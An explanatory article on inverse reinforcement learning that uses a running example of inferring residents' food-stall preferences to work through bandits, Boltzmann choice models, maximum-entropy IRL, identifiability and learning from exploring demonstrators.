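# Inferring a community's values by watching many of its members act

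## The newcomer's problem

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent values from what it does. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it as inferring an agent's reward function from its policy (its rule for choosing actions) or from its observed behaviour. A reward function scores how good each action or outcome is for the agent. When an observer can watch a whole population, the observer can ask what its members all value. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe Google Maps as the largest published real-world use of IRL they know of. A team used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and recommendations based on the estimate improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

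A smaller example shows the difficulties more clearly. Three food stalls, A, B and C, stand on a town square. On average, a meal at A is worth 1.0 to every resident, a meal at B 0.7 and a meal at C 0.2. Individual meals vary, so a resident has to eat at a stall several times to learn much about it. A newcomer sits on a bench and records where each person eats each day, but she never sees how much they enjoy the food. Some have eaten on the square for years, while others arrived last week and are still trying the stalls. What can she conclude about what the residents like?

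### The basic terms

A *state* is the situation an agent faces when it chooses, such as the weather and which stalls are open. An *action* is something the agent can do in that state, such as eating at B. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. A *Markov decision process* (MDP) consists of states, actions, a reward function and a description of how actions change the state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

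In symbols, an MDP is a tuple $(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, P, R, \gamma)$. Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states, $\mathcal{A}$ the set of actions, $P(s' \mid s, a)$ the probability of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and $R(s,a)$ the reward. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. An agent with policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ tries to make

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

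as large as possible. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from rewards and looks for a good policy. IRL starts from the same tuple with $R$ missing, adds a record of states and actions, and looks for $R$.

If the state never changes, the MDP is a *bandit*, a repeated choice among options ("arms") whose average rewards the agent does not know. The name comes from slot machines. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, describe a gambler who repeatedly chooses which machine to play, balancing exploiting machines that paid well before against exploring ones that might pay better. The stalls are a three-armed bandit with $R(A) = 1.0$, $R(B) = 0.7$ and $R(C) = 0.2$. The *gap* of an arm is the difference between the best arm's average reward and its own, $\Delta_a = R(a^*) - R(a)$, where $a^*$ is the best arm, so $\Delta_B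 = 0.3$ and $\Delta_C = 0.8$.

*Regret* is the reward an agent loses by not taking the best option from the start. If $n_a(T)$ counts the visits to arm $a$ in $T$ days, then

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(R(a^*) - R(a_t)\big) = \sum_a \Delta_a\, n_a(T).$$

Regret here is strictly pseudo-regret, which compares averages and ignores the luck of particular meals. A resident who spends ten lunches on five visits to A, three to B and two to C has a regret of $3 \times 0.3 + 2 \times 0.8 = 2.5$, or 0.25 a lunch. If he eats at A from then on, his regret after a hundred lunches is 0.025 a lunch. An agent whose regret per round falls towards zero in this way is called a *no-regret* learner, although this resident still lost 2.5 in total. The newcomer can count his visits but can't compute his regret, because she doesn't know the gaps of 0.3 and 0.8.

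### Many residents, one reward

Now let there be $M$ residents. The literature calls each of them a *demonstrator*, whether or not he is an expert or means to teach anybody. Resident $m$ leaves behind a history

$$h_m = (s_{m,1}, a_{m,1}, s_{m,2}, a_{m,2}, \ldots, s_{m,T}, a_{m,T}).$$

After each action, resident $m$ also receives a reward that averages $R(s_{m,t}, a_{m,t})$, and he uses it to decide where to eat next. The newcomer has only $\mathcal{D} = \{h_1, \ldots, h_M\}$, from which she wants to compute an estimate $\hat{R}$ of the one function $R$. The residents' policies can differ, and each can change from week to week, even though $R$ does not change.

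The newcomer needs to keep each person's history separate, because different histories can produce the same totals. Suppose she kept only the totals, 500 visits to A and 500 to C. Everybody may have started at C and moved to A, which suggests that A is better, or everybody may have moved the other way. Or half the town may always have eaten at A and half at C, in which case she should doubt that there is a single $R$ to find.

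Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, treat the case $M = 1$, where a learner sees its own rewards and a predictor sees only the learner's states and actions. The crowd setup is $M$ copies of theirs with the same $R$. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the crowd setup, since several imperfect demonstrators act in the same MDP and the observer looks for rewards compatible with all of them. Kim and colleagues have in mind human raters of language models and robot operators of mixed skill. Unlike the newcomer, their observer is told an upper limit on how far each demonstrator's behaviour falls short of the best.

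### What the setup takes for granted

Reading a single $R$ off the histories rests on three assumptions, and they can fail separately:

- The residents have a *common reward*: the same $R$ describes all of them.
- The residents satisfy the *consistency assumption*: their actions follow, in a known way, from what they care about and what they believe.
- The newcomer sees the relevant choices and circumstances, meaning the options each resident had and the state in which he chose.

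Suppose one man eats at C every day for a year. He may like C's food more than his neighbours do, so the reward is not common. He may share their tastes but have fallen into a habit that serves him badly, so his actions do not follow from his tastes in the way the newcomer supposes. Or C may be the only stall that takes his meal vouchers, which the newcomer cannot see from the bench. She would record the same visits in her notebook in all three cases. If she is sure of any two of the assumptions, she can conclude that the third is false, but she cannot tell which one is false from the visits alone.

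The third assumption is less safe than it looks, because an observer sees the option an agent took but has to guess which others he was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because he never noticed the cheaper, fuller packet beside it. A robot that assumes he compared the two concludes that he likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

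Freedman and colleagues then measured the damage in small grid worlds. A simulated person chose the best route from one set of options, and a robot inferred his reward while assuming a different set. The median loss was zero for every type of error they tried, because the robot's mistaken beliefs usually led it to the same plan. Some losses were severe, however, when the robot wrongly assumed that the person had the best option and each set also contained options that the other lacked. These losses could be ten times the largest ones from the neighbouring types of error, and in the extreme case the robot came to believe the opposite of the truth. The same mistake can happen in the square. If A stands behind the church and half the town has never found it, those residents settle on B, and a newcomer who assumes these residents know all three stalls will rank B above A on their evidence.

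Unseen circumstances can mislead the newcomer in a different way. Rawat and Rust explain that a person who follows a strict rule appears to choose at random when the analyst sees only part of what that person sees, as econometricians routinely assume. Suppose a resident eats at A on dry days and at B on wet ones because A has no awning. A newcomer who doesn't record the weather sees that he switches between the two, and may think the resident is still making up his mind.

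### Best stall, ranking or gaps

Answers to "What do they value?" can be more or less informative. The weakest gives only the best action, $a^* = \arg\max_a R(a)$, which is stall A. A ranking, $R(A) > R(B) > R(C)$, is more informative. The strongest of the three gives the sizes of the gaps, 0.3 and 0.8, which also determine the ranking.

How much the newcomer needs to know depends on what she wants to do. To get a good lunch tomorrow, she only needs to know which stall is best, and she could copy an experienced resident without inferring anything. If A closes, she needs the ranking to know that B comes next. The ranking is not enough when her choice involves chance or a trade-off. Suppose A sells out on half of all days, and anyone who finds it sold out has time only for C. Heading for A is then worth $0.5 \times 1.0 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.6$ on average, so B, at 0.7, is the better plan. If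 B were worth 0.5, the ranking would be the same, but heading for A would be better.

Predicting behaviour in changed circumstances is also the usual reason for wanting a reward function. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that imitating agents in their current environment is a less ambitious goal than predicting what they will do in a different one. Rawat and Rust give the example of the Danish tax on new cars, which has been among the highest in the world for so long that past data contain almost no variation from which to predict the effect of a cut. Economists therefore estimated car buyers' preferences under the existing tax and used them to simulate other taxes, which a ranking of cars alone would not have allowed. They found that a lower tax on new cars with a higher one on petrol would leave most Danes better off, raise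 more revenue and reduce emissions.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that if the observer knows only that a resident is a no-regret learner, she can count on learning only his best action. She can do this by guessing each day that the best stall is the one he visited the day before. If she ate at the stalls she guessed, her regret would be at most his plus one. No method has a comparable guarantee for estimating the size of the rewards, because for any method there is some no-regret learner on whom her total error keeps growing in proportion to the number of days.

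Ranking the options is harder than identifying the best one, but easier than estimating their values. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, remark that an observer can rank options by counting how often the demonstrator chose each, and that estimating their values is much more demanding. Counting works only if the demonstrator gives up on worse options sooner. If a resident tries B and C equally often before settling on A, the counts don't show which of those two he prefers.

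The first of two complications with the gaps is that they leave out the overall level. Guo and colleagues note that adding the same amount to every arm does not change the behaviour of any natural demonstrator. Stalls worth 11.0, 10.7 and 10.2 would draw the same visits as stalls worth 1.0, 0.7 and 0.2, so the newcomer cannot tell whether lunch at A is very good or only the least bad on the square. The level is not *identifiable*, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind would not reveal it.

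The other complication is that a resident acts on the gaps he believes in, which may differ from the true ones. In *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026) make this distinction and argue that, without further information, a learner's actions can reveal only his beliefs about rewards. A man who had two bad lunches at B may put its value at 0.4 and act on a gap of 0.6, when the true gap is 0.3. The newcomer needs his 0.6 to predict where he will eat tomorrow, but she needs the true 0.3 to choose her own lunch. Once he has settled on A, watching him for longer doesn't help, because many different gaps produce practically the same behaviour.

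### Where the question came from

Cao and colleagues trace this problem to the control theorist Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether one could recover the cost function behind an optimal controller by watching the controller work. Economists took up similar questions in the 1970s. Stuart Russell brought the problem to machine learning in a three-page conference abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998). In a passage that Guo and colleagues quote, he asked whether an observer could determine the reward function "by observation during, rather than after, learning". On the square, an observer who arrives after a resident has finished learning sees him eat at A every day, while one who watches him learn sees his early visits to B and C, and when he gave up on each.

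The first algorithms appeared in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), in which Andrew Ng and Russell assumed that the observed behaviour was already optimal and characterised every reward function that would make it so. Two of their three algorithms require the agent's complete policy, while the third needs only a finite set of observed trajectories. The main difficulty in all three was what Ng and Russell called degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the same behaviour optimal.

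The stalls show how many different rewards can fit the same behaviour. If a resident chooses optimally and always eats at A, the newcomer can infer only that $R(A) \geq R(B)$ and $R(A) \geq R(C)$. The true values $(1.0, 0.7, 0.2)$ satisfy this, but so do $(1.0, 0.2, 0.7)$ and $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$. Cao and colleagues single out constant rewards, like the last of these, as a pathological case because they make every action optimal and so fit any behaviour. Ng and Russell's remedy was to choose the reward that best separates the observed policy from the alternatives, which they could do efficiently by linear programming. With rewards between 0 and 1, that rule gives $(1, 0, 0)$ here. This correctly identifies the best stall but values both B and C at zero, which nothing the resident did supports.

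Observing more residents does not rule out the constant reward either, at least on this way of reasoning. Kim and colleagues keep every reward under which each demonstrator falls short of the best by no more than his declared limit, and they prove that this set never grows as demonstrators join. If all stalls are worth the same, though, nobody falls short wherever he eats, so no history can exclude the constant reward. Yet a newcomer who sees a thousand people independently end up at A would surely not conclude that they are indifferent, since indifferent people would have spread out. This inference depends on how often people take the better option, so she needs a choice model, a rule that gives the probability of each action for a given reward and set of beliefs.

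## Assuming that agents act on what they care about

A choice model makes the consistency assumption precise. It gives the probability

$$P(a \mid s, R, b)$$

that a resident in state $s$ takes action $a$ if his reward function is $R$ and his beliefs are $b$. Beliefs are whatever he takes to be true of his options, such as that A is closed on Mondays. If each resident decides for himself, and each choice depends only on that day's state and beliefs, the newcomer can multiply these probabilities to get the probability of her whole notebook:

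$$P(\mathcal{D} \mid R, b) = \prod_{m=1}^{M} \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(a_{m,t} \mid s_{m,t}, R, b_{m,t}).$$

Statisticians call this the *likelihood*. It leads from values to actions, and the newcomer wants to go the other way. Bayes' rule reverses the direction. If she takes the beliefs as known,

$$P(R \mid \mathcal{D}, b) = \frac{P(\mathcal{D} \mid R, b)\, P(R)}{\sum_{R'} P(\mathcal{D} \mid R', b)\, P(R')}.$$

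The *prior* $P(R)$ is how plausible she found each reward function before she sat down on the bench, and the *posterior* on the left is how plausible she should find it now.

Ramachandran and Amir (2007) brought this approach to IRL in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They argued that the observer should keep a probability distribution over reward functions, because behaviour usually fits many of them. An observer who knows nothing can start with a uniform prior, and one who expects most states to matter little can use a prior that peaks at zero. With such a peaked prior, and if the demonstrator's complete policy is known and optimal, the most probable reward function is the one that Ng and Russell's algorithm returns. The newcomer also needn't include the chance of rain in her likelihood. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the probabilities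 of moving between states appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so they cancel. She may still need them to work out what an action leads to.

The newcomer needs to assume some link of this kind to infer the town's values. If she doesn't assume that values affect actions, each action has the same probability under every $R$, the likelihood cancels, and her posterior still equals her prior after she has seen a thousand visits to A. She could still predict that people will go on eating at A, but she couldn't say that A is any good. Even the direction of the link is an assumption, since a town that sought out the worst food could produce the same notebook.

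### Exact optimality

Under the strictest model, a resident always takes a best action:

$$P(a \mid s, R) = \begin{cases} 1/|A^*(s)| & \text{if } a \in A^*(s) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad A^*(s) = \arg\max_a Q^*(s,a).$$

Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward he can expect if he takes $a$ now and acts as well as possible afterwards. Today's lunch doesn't change tomorrow's options, so the stall on the square with the highest $R$ also has the highest $Q^*$.

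This model gives the newcomer no parameter to guess, and it suits some choices. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, remark that people would hardly leave a choice between $10 and $20 to chance. But the model fails when residents' choices vary. A single lunch at C has probability zero unless C is at least as good as A and B, so if a resident tries all three stalls, the newcomer can only conclude that they are equally good. Rawat and Rust call it statistical degeneracy when people who appear to the observer to be in the same state choose differently and the model cannot explain it.

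An agent that always picks its best option also doesn't reveal how much it prefers that option to the others. *Human irrationality* (2021) proves that in some decision problems a perfectly rational agent's behaviour carries no information about the reward, while a noisier agent's behaviour identifies it completely.

### Boltzmann rationality

That noisier agent is *Boltzmann-rational*, which means that he takes better actions more often, but not always:

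$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s,a')\big)}.$$

The *rationality parameter* $\beta$ sets how strongly he favors better stalls. At $\beta = 0$ he chooses uniformly at random, and as $\beta$ grows he gets closer to always choosing the best one. With $\beta = 2$ the three stalls have weights $e^{2.0} = 7.39$, $e^{1.4} = 4.06$ and $e^{0.4} = 1.49$, which add up to 12.94. He therefore eats at A on about 57% of days, at B on 31% and at C on 12%.

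Ramachandran and Amir chose this form partly because it is easy to work with, but economists have a better argument for it. Rawat and Rust derive the same formula by assuming that people never make mistakes. Each day, every stall gets a bonus or penalty that only the resident knows, such as a craving or a friend in the queue. The resident then picks the stall with the highest total. If these shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) with scale $1/\beta$, the observer sees exactly the Boltzmann shares. At $\beta = 2$ the shocks have a standard deviation of about 0.64, twice the gap between A and B, which is large enough to explain why B gets so many visits.

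The newcomer gets the same estimate of average tastes whether a lunch at C is a slip or a craving, but her view of that lunch should differ. The man would have been better off at A if it was a slip, while C was the right place for him that day if it was a craving.

A Boltzmann model also lets her reject the constant reward, which fits every history if she assumes only that people choose well. Suppose she considers three reward functions equally plausible: the true one, one with the values of A and B exchanged, and one with every stall at 0.5. She then sees a resident eat six lunches at A, three at B and one at C. Under the constant reward, this record has a probability of $(1/3)^{10}$. Under the true reward, its probability is $0.57^6 \times 0.31^3 \times 0.12$, about seven times as high. Her posterior is 76.8% for the true reward, 12.7% for the exchanged one and 10.5% for the constant one.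 After a hundred lunches in the same proportions, the combined posterior probability of the two wrong rewards is less than one in ten million.

She can choose her own lunch without settling on one of the three. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the best policy for an uncertain observer is the one optimal for the posterior average of the reward functions. After ten lunches, the average rewards are 0.91 for A, 0.72 for B and 0.23 for C, so she should eat at A.

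They also tested their method on simulated agents in random MDPs of 10 to 1,000 states. Some agents had stopped learning before they reached the best policy, and others planned only a fixed number of steps ahead. Neither kind followed the Boltzmann formula exactly, yet the method recovered rewards closer to the true ones than Ng and Russell's algorithm did.

### What the shares reveal, and what they leave open

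With enough lunches the newcomer can read the gaps from the shares directly. Dividing one Boltzmann probability by another removes the denominator:

$$\log \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \beta\,\big(R(A) - R(B)\big) = 2 \times 0.3 = 0.6, \qquad \log \frac{P(A)}{P(C)} = 2 \times 0.8 = 1.6.$$

She observes the 0.6 and the 1.6, but not the value of $\beta$, which is 2. Rewards twice as large with $\beta = 1$ would produce the same visits, and so would rewards a tenth as large with $\beta = 20$. More observations wouldn't help her separate $\beta$ from the scale of the reward, because only their product affects what anyone does. She can still work out the ratio of the gaps, since $1.6 / 0.6 = 0.8 / 0.3$. Whatever $\beta$ is, C falls short of A by about 2.7 times as much as B does.

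With that ratio, the newcomer can make some decisions that she couldn't make from a ranking alone. Suppose again that A sometimes sells out and leaves latecomers only C. She should head for A rather than B if the chance of finding food at A exceeds $(R(B) - R(C)) / (R(A) - R(C))$. She can compute this from the shares as $1.0 / 1.6 = 0.625$, so if A sells out on half of all days, she should go to B.

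Comparing people is harder. If a second resident eats 46% of his lunches at A and 34% at B, he may have the same tastes and half the $\beta$, or the same $\beta$ and gaps half as wide.

A perfect fit therefore proves little. Rawat and Rust note that an observer can always take the logarithm of each choice probability as the reward. For the stalls, this gives rewards of −0.56, −1.16 and −2.16, which reproduce the visits exactly with $\beta = 1$. On the square, these rewards are also correct up to scale and an added constant. But when an action changes the next state, the logarithm mixes the action's own reward with the value of the state it leads to.

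Even knowing $\beta$ does not remove every ambiguity. According to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), two kinds of change to the reward leave a Boltzmann-rational policy with known $\beta$ the same. The first moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward. The second, called potential shaping, adds $\gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ for any function $\Phi$ of the state. With only one state, as on the square, potential shaping adds the same amount to every stall's reward.

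In practice, observers often pick a value for $\beta$. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes this as the standard approach in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where developers infer a reward function from people's comparisons of a model's outputs. In simulations, *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types* (2022) found that fitting $\beta$ gave better reward estimates than fixing it at 1, especially when the simulated people were noisy. Setting $\beta$ too high hurt the estimates more than setting it too low. With the stalls, for example, a lunch at C has a probability of 12% under the true reward if $\beta = 2$, but about one in 3,000 if $\beta = 10$, so an observer who overestimates how carefully the residents choose may reject the true reward after one odd lunch. To fit $\beta$, she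 needs something else to fix the scale of the rewards, such as choices whose rewards she already knows.

The Boltzmann model is also inaccurate when options resemble each other. Jern and colleagues cite the economist Daniel McFadden's example of a commuter who can drive or take a red bus. If a blue bus joins the route, bus passengers should split between the two colours and drivers should keep driving, but the Boltzmann formula predicts that some drivers will switch to the bus. The same error distorts values inferred from choices. If B's owner opens an identical stall next door and B's customers divide evenly between the two, each gets about 16% of visits. At $\beta = 2$ the newcomer then infers a gap of 0.65 between A and B instead of 0.3, though no meal has changed. Choice models with correlated shocks avoid this error but need more computation. The formula also treats departures from the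 best option as random, so a newcomer who uses it would mistake a bias that pushes everybody the same way for a preference.

### Whole sequences of actions

A driver crossing a city makes dozens of choices that only make sense together. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore assigned probabilities to entire paths. They described each path $\zeta$ by its feature counts $f_\zeta$, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and gave each feature a reward weight in a vector $\theta$. Many probability distributions over paths have the same average feature counts as the observed drivers. Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the one that spreads probability as evenly as those averages allow. It has the form

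$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp(\theta^\top f_\zeta)}{\sum_{\zeta'} \exp(\theta^\top f_{\zeta'})}.$$

Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and paths with higher rewards are exponentially more likely. The observer adjusts the weights $\theta$ until the model's expected feature counts match the observed ones. The model needs no separate $\beta$, because scaling the weights has the same effect.

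The maximum-entropy model's advantage over the step-by-step Boltzmann model appears when routes overlap. Suppose three routes to a destination are equally good, but two of them share a first stretch of road before they divide. A step-by-step Boltzmann driver sees two equally good first moves, so he takes the separate route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. In the maximum-entropy model, each route has a probability of one third. Rawat and Rust give the equation that connects the two models. The driver values a junction at $\log \sum_a \exp Q(s,a)$, with shocks of scale 1, so a second fork with two equal roads is worth $\log 2$ more than a single road and attracts twice the traffic. In their economic reading, the driver gains from the extra fork because he can take whichever road suits him when he gets there.

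Ziebart and colleagues applied the model to 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whom they treated as having one collective reward function. Over 12 weeks the drivers covered more than 100,000 miles on a network of over 300,000 road segments. The researchers discarded about 30% of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy. They fitted the weights on a fifth of the rest and predicted the routes of the remaining 7,403. On average the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the one the driver took. The step-by-step Boltzmann model reached 77.3%, and assuming that drivers take the fastest route reached 72.4%. Most of the improvement over the fastest-route assumption therefore came from inferring the drivers' preferences, and a smaller part came from the choice of model.

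The path formula is exact only when the outcome of each action is certain. For uncertain outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues had to assume that chance has little effect on behaviour. The blue bus problem also arises here, because the formula treats two routes that differ by a single side street as separate alternatives and gives them too much probability in total.

### Acting on limited beliefs

So far every resident has known what his options are worth. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, point out that real people have false beliefs, plan poorly, and make choices that are inconsistent over time. An observer can build such limits into the choice model. For beliefs, she replaces the true value of an action with the value the agent expects:

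$$P(a \mid s, R, b) \propto \exp\Big(\beta\; \mathbb{E}_{w \sim b}\big[Q(s,a; w, R)\big]\Big),$$

where $w$ is a way the world might be and $b$ gives the probability he attaches to it. Poor planning enters through $Q$, for instance by letting him look only a few steps ahead.

This model can represent someone who acts sensibly on a false belief, which the stricter models cannot. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, imagines Ben taking a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and believe the can contains tuna. An observer who knows that Ben hates anchovies has reason to think he made a mistake.

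Suppose the newcomer sees a man on the square eat at B. If he has the true reward, which ranks A highest, and knows that A is open, the probability that he eats at B is 31%. If he has the same reward but thinks A is closed, he chooses between B and C, and the probability rises to 73%. If the values of A and B were swapped, so that he preferred B, he would eat there 57% of the time even if he knew A was open. The visit is therefore stronger evidence that he prefers A and wrongly thinks it is closed than that he prefers B and knows A is open, unless the newcomer has other evidence about what he believes.

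Economists usually close this gap by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Rawat and Rust describe this as a strong assumption. They also describe researchers who ran the inference the other way. Because professional tennis players plainly want to win the game, the researchers treated the reward as known and used the direction of serves to infer what the servers believed about their chances. When neither the reward nor the beliefs are known, each extra limit the newcomer allows for gives her another way to explain the same lunch.

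### Why rely on actions at all

Watching where people eat has an advantage over asking them what they like, though it requires the newcomer to make the demanding consistency assumption. A resident has to give up a lunch at A to eat at C, but not to praise it.

The newcomer also doesn't need to speak the residents' language, and the residents don't need to be able to state what they value. In the taxi study, Ziebart and colleagues inferred a fixed penalty equivalent to 1.4 seconds for every extra road segment on a route, a figure no driver is likely to have volunteered.

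The residents also don't have to cooperate, although it helps if they do. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) had 60 people move through a small grid to a goal, some for their own reward and some to show a partner where the goal was. Those showing the goal took a path that singled it out on an average of 1.82 of every three relevant trials, compared with 1.05 for the others. In a second experiment with 60 people, the demonstrators made detours and loops over safe tiles to point them out. These detours violate the usual choice model, but a standard IRL algorithm learned the rewards better from them than from efficient routes.

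An observer who watches people act can learn only about the values they get a chance to act on. De Font-Reaulx values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, but has never had occasion to show it. An observer can also mistake a means for an end. If Miriam gets a flu vaccination, a simple IRL method may infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding, when she only wants to avoid the flu. The method would then predict that she would still want the injection if she became immune.

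### Do people infer preferences this way?

Psychologists have tested whether people invert a choice model when they infer what others like. Jern and colleagues gave 85 students cards that each showed someone's choice between bags of sweets or, for half the students, between sets of electric shocks. Every chosen option contained an item X. The students ranked 47 choices by how strongly each suggested that the person liked X or, for shocks, could tolerate it. Choosing X alone over a bag of four other sweets is strong evidence of liking X, while choosing a bag of X and three others over a single sweet is weak evidence, because almost anyone would do that.

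The researchers then applied Bayes' rule to a Boltzmann model without fitting any parameter to the students' answers. Its ranking correlated with the students' average ranking at 0.98 for sweets and 0.90 for shocks. For sweets, a rival model that scored ten features of each choice did no better, even with its weights fitted to the students' rankings. For shocks, a model with only two features beat the Bayesian one, and a single feature described 21 of 39 students better, so some people probably used a simpler rule.

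The results support inversion in general more than the Boltzmann formula in particular. When the researchers made choice probabilities proportional to value instead, the correlation for sweets was still 0.96. But people seem to expect some noise. In another experiment, 30 participants compared pairs of choices that would be equally informative if everyone always took the best option. On that assumption, seeing someone pick X over A again adds no information, yet participants took the repetition as stronger evidence that the person liked X. In all eight pairs, they leaned the way the noisy model predicted.

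Collette, Pauli and colleagues (2017), in *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain*, asked whether observers infer rewards or merely copy. They scanned 43 people who watched another player choose between slot machines that dispensed food. The participants never saw what came out. In each of two sessions, they watched a player make 100 choices, interspersed with 50 of their own. One player shared their tastes and the other had roughly opposite ones, so copying would work with the first player but fail badly with the second.

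Participants chose the machine that was best for them about equally often in both cases. A model that inferred the machines' payouts predicted participants' choices better than an imitation model for almost every participant, even though the imitation model could reverse the preferences of a player unlike the participant. Activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, which earlier studies had linked to thinking about other minds, tracked how good each machine was for the player being watched, whether or not the participant shared that player's tastes.

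These observers had an easier task than the newcomer in one respect, because they had already learned the players' tastes and only had to work out what the machines paid. But the players, which were computer simulations, were harder to interpret than the residents in the models above. They began knowing nothing about the machines and learned by trying them, so their early choices reflected ignorance as well as taste. Ramachandran and Amir explicitly exclude such agents, because the likelihood in their model requires a demonstrator who has a fixed policy and is not exploring.

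## Learning from agents who are still exploring

If the newcomer left out everybody who was still exploring, she would lose her best evidence about the gaps. A resident who has settled on A goes there every day whether B is worth 0.7 or 0.99. But while he was still comparing the stalls, he would soon have noticed that B was worse if it was worth 0.2, and might have gone back and forth for years if it was worth 0.99. The day he gave up on B is therefore evidence of how much worse B is.

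### Working backwards from the last visit

Guo and colleagues turned this idea into an estimation method. In their *inverse bandit* problem, an observer estimates each arm's average reward by watching which arms a single demonstrator pulls, and in what order, without seeing any rewards. Because the pulls don't reveal the overall level of the rewards, Guo and colleagues tell the observer the best arm's average reward, but not which arm it is. The observer also knows which learning algorithm the demonstrator uses.

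The easiest algorithm to work backwards from is *successive elimination*. In each round the demonstrator eats once at every stall still in the running, and he keeps an average for each. After $n$ rounds he allows each average a margin of error, or *confidence width*, of

$$C(n) = \sqrt{\frac{2 \log T}{n}},$$

where $T$ is the total number of lunches he plans for. He drops a stall for good once its average is at least $2C(n)$ below the best one. The observer reverses this in three steps:

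1. She takes the most visited stall to be the best.
2. For each other stall, she counts the visits $n$ up to and including the last.
3. She estimates that stall's gap as $2C(n)$. After the last visit the two averages were at least that far apart, and one round earlier they were still too close for him to drop the stall, so their difference must have been close to $2C(n)$.

Suppose a resident plans for 10,000 lunches. With the true gaps of 0.8 and 0.3, he drops C after about 115 visits and B after about 819. The newcomer sees only these two counts, and from them she calculates the gaps as $2\sqrt{18.42/115} = 0.80$ and $2\sqrt{18.42/819} = 0.30$. If B were worth 0.99, he would need more than 700,000 visits to rule it out, so he would still be eating there after all 10,000 lunches. She can therefore tell whether B is worth 0.7 or 0.99, which she could never do by watching a settled expert.

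Ten thousand lunches take 27 years, and few people would be that patient. A real resident might use much narrower widths, and the newcomer might not know how narrow. Guo and colleagues point out that even then she could estimate the gaps up to a common scale. The square root of $819/115$ is about 2.7, so C falls short of A by 2.7 times as much as B does, whatever the widths. She could get the same ratio from the visit shares of a Boltzmann-rational resident.

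An *upper-confidence-bound* learner mixes exploring with exploiting. Each day he adds to each stall's average a confidence width based on his visits to that stall, and he eats wherever the total is highest. A stall that he has rarely tried gets a large bonus, so he never rules one out completely. The observer looks for his last visit to B that came before another visit to A. On that day B's total was at least as high as A's, and by his next visit to A the order had reversed. The two totals must have been nearly equal, which means that the difference between the averages was close to the difference between the bonuses:

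$$R(A) - R(B) \approx C(n_B) - C(n_A).$$

If he had eaten at B 152 times and at A 8,000 times by then, she estimates a gap of $0.348 - 0.048 = 0.30$.

In both cases the observer needs the order of the visits and the exact rule. Textbook results establish only that a good learner visits a worse arm roughly $\log T / \Delta_a^2$ times, up to a constant that can differ between arms. Guo and colleagues show that if an observer estimates the gap from the total count using one guessed constant, her error does not shrink however long she watches.

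### Better learners reveal less

The demonstrator's own experience limits what anybody can learn from him. Guo and colleagues prove this for arms that pay either 0 or 1, with averages between 0.25 and 0.75. For any such set of arms and any worse arm $a$, there is a second, slightly different set such that, in at least one of the two, every observer's expected error about that arm is no smaller than

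$$\frac{1}{16\sqrt{\bar{n}_a}}.$$

Here $\bar{n}_a$ is the average number of times the demonstrator pulls the arm. If this average is 25, the bound is $1/(16 \times 5) = 0.0125$. If it is less than 1, the bound stays at 1/16.

The proof compares two towns that are identical except that stall B is worth about 0.061 more in one of them. A resident's behaviour can differ between the towns only because of the meals he eats at B. 25 meals are too few to separate such close values reliably, so no event in his history is more than 50 percentage points more likely in one town than in the other. Any observer's estimate of B's value therefore has an expected error of at least $\frac{0.061}{2} \times (1 - 0.5) = 0.015$ in one of the towns. The theorem rounds this bound down to a simpler expression.

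The same argument holds if the observer sees every reward, so the limit does not come from seeing only actions. Not seeing the rewards makes surprisingly little difference, since the error of the two estimators above shrinks as fast as the error from averaging the rewards, up to a logarithmic factor. The bound also understates the error. An observer who saw 25 meals, each good or bad with equal chance, and averaged them would typically be off by about 0.08.

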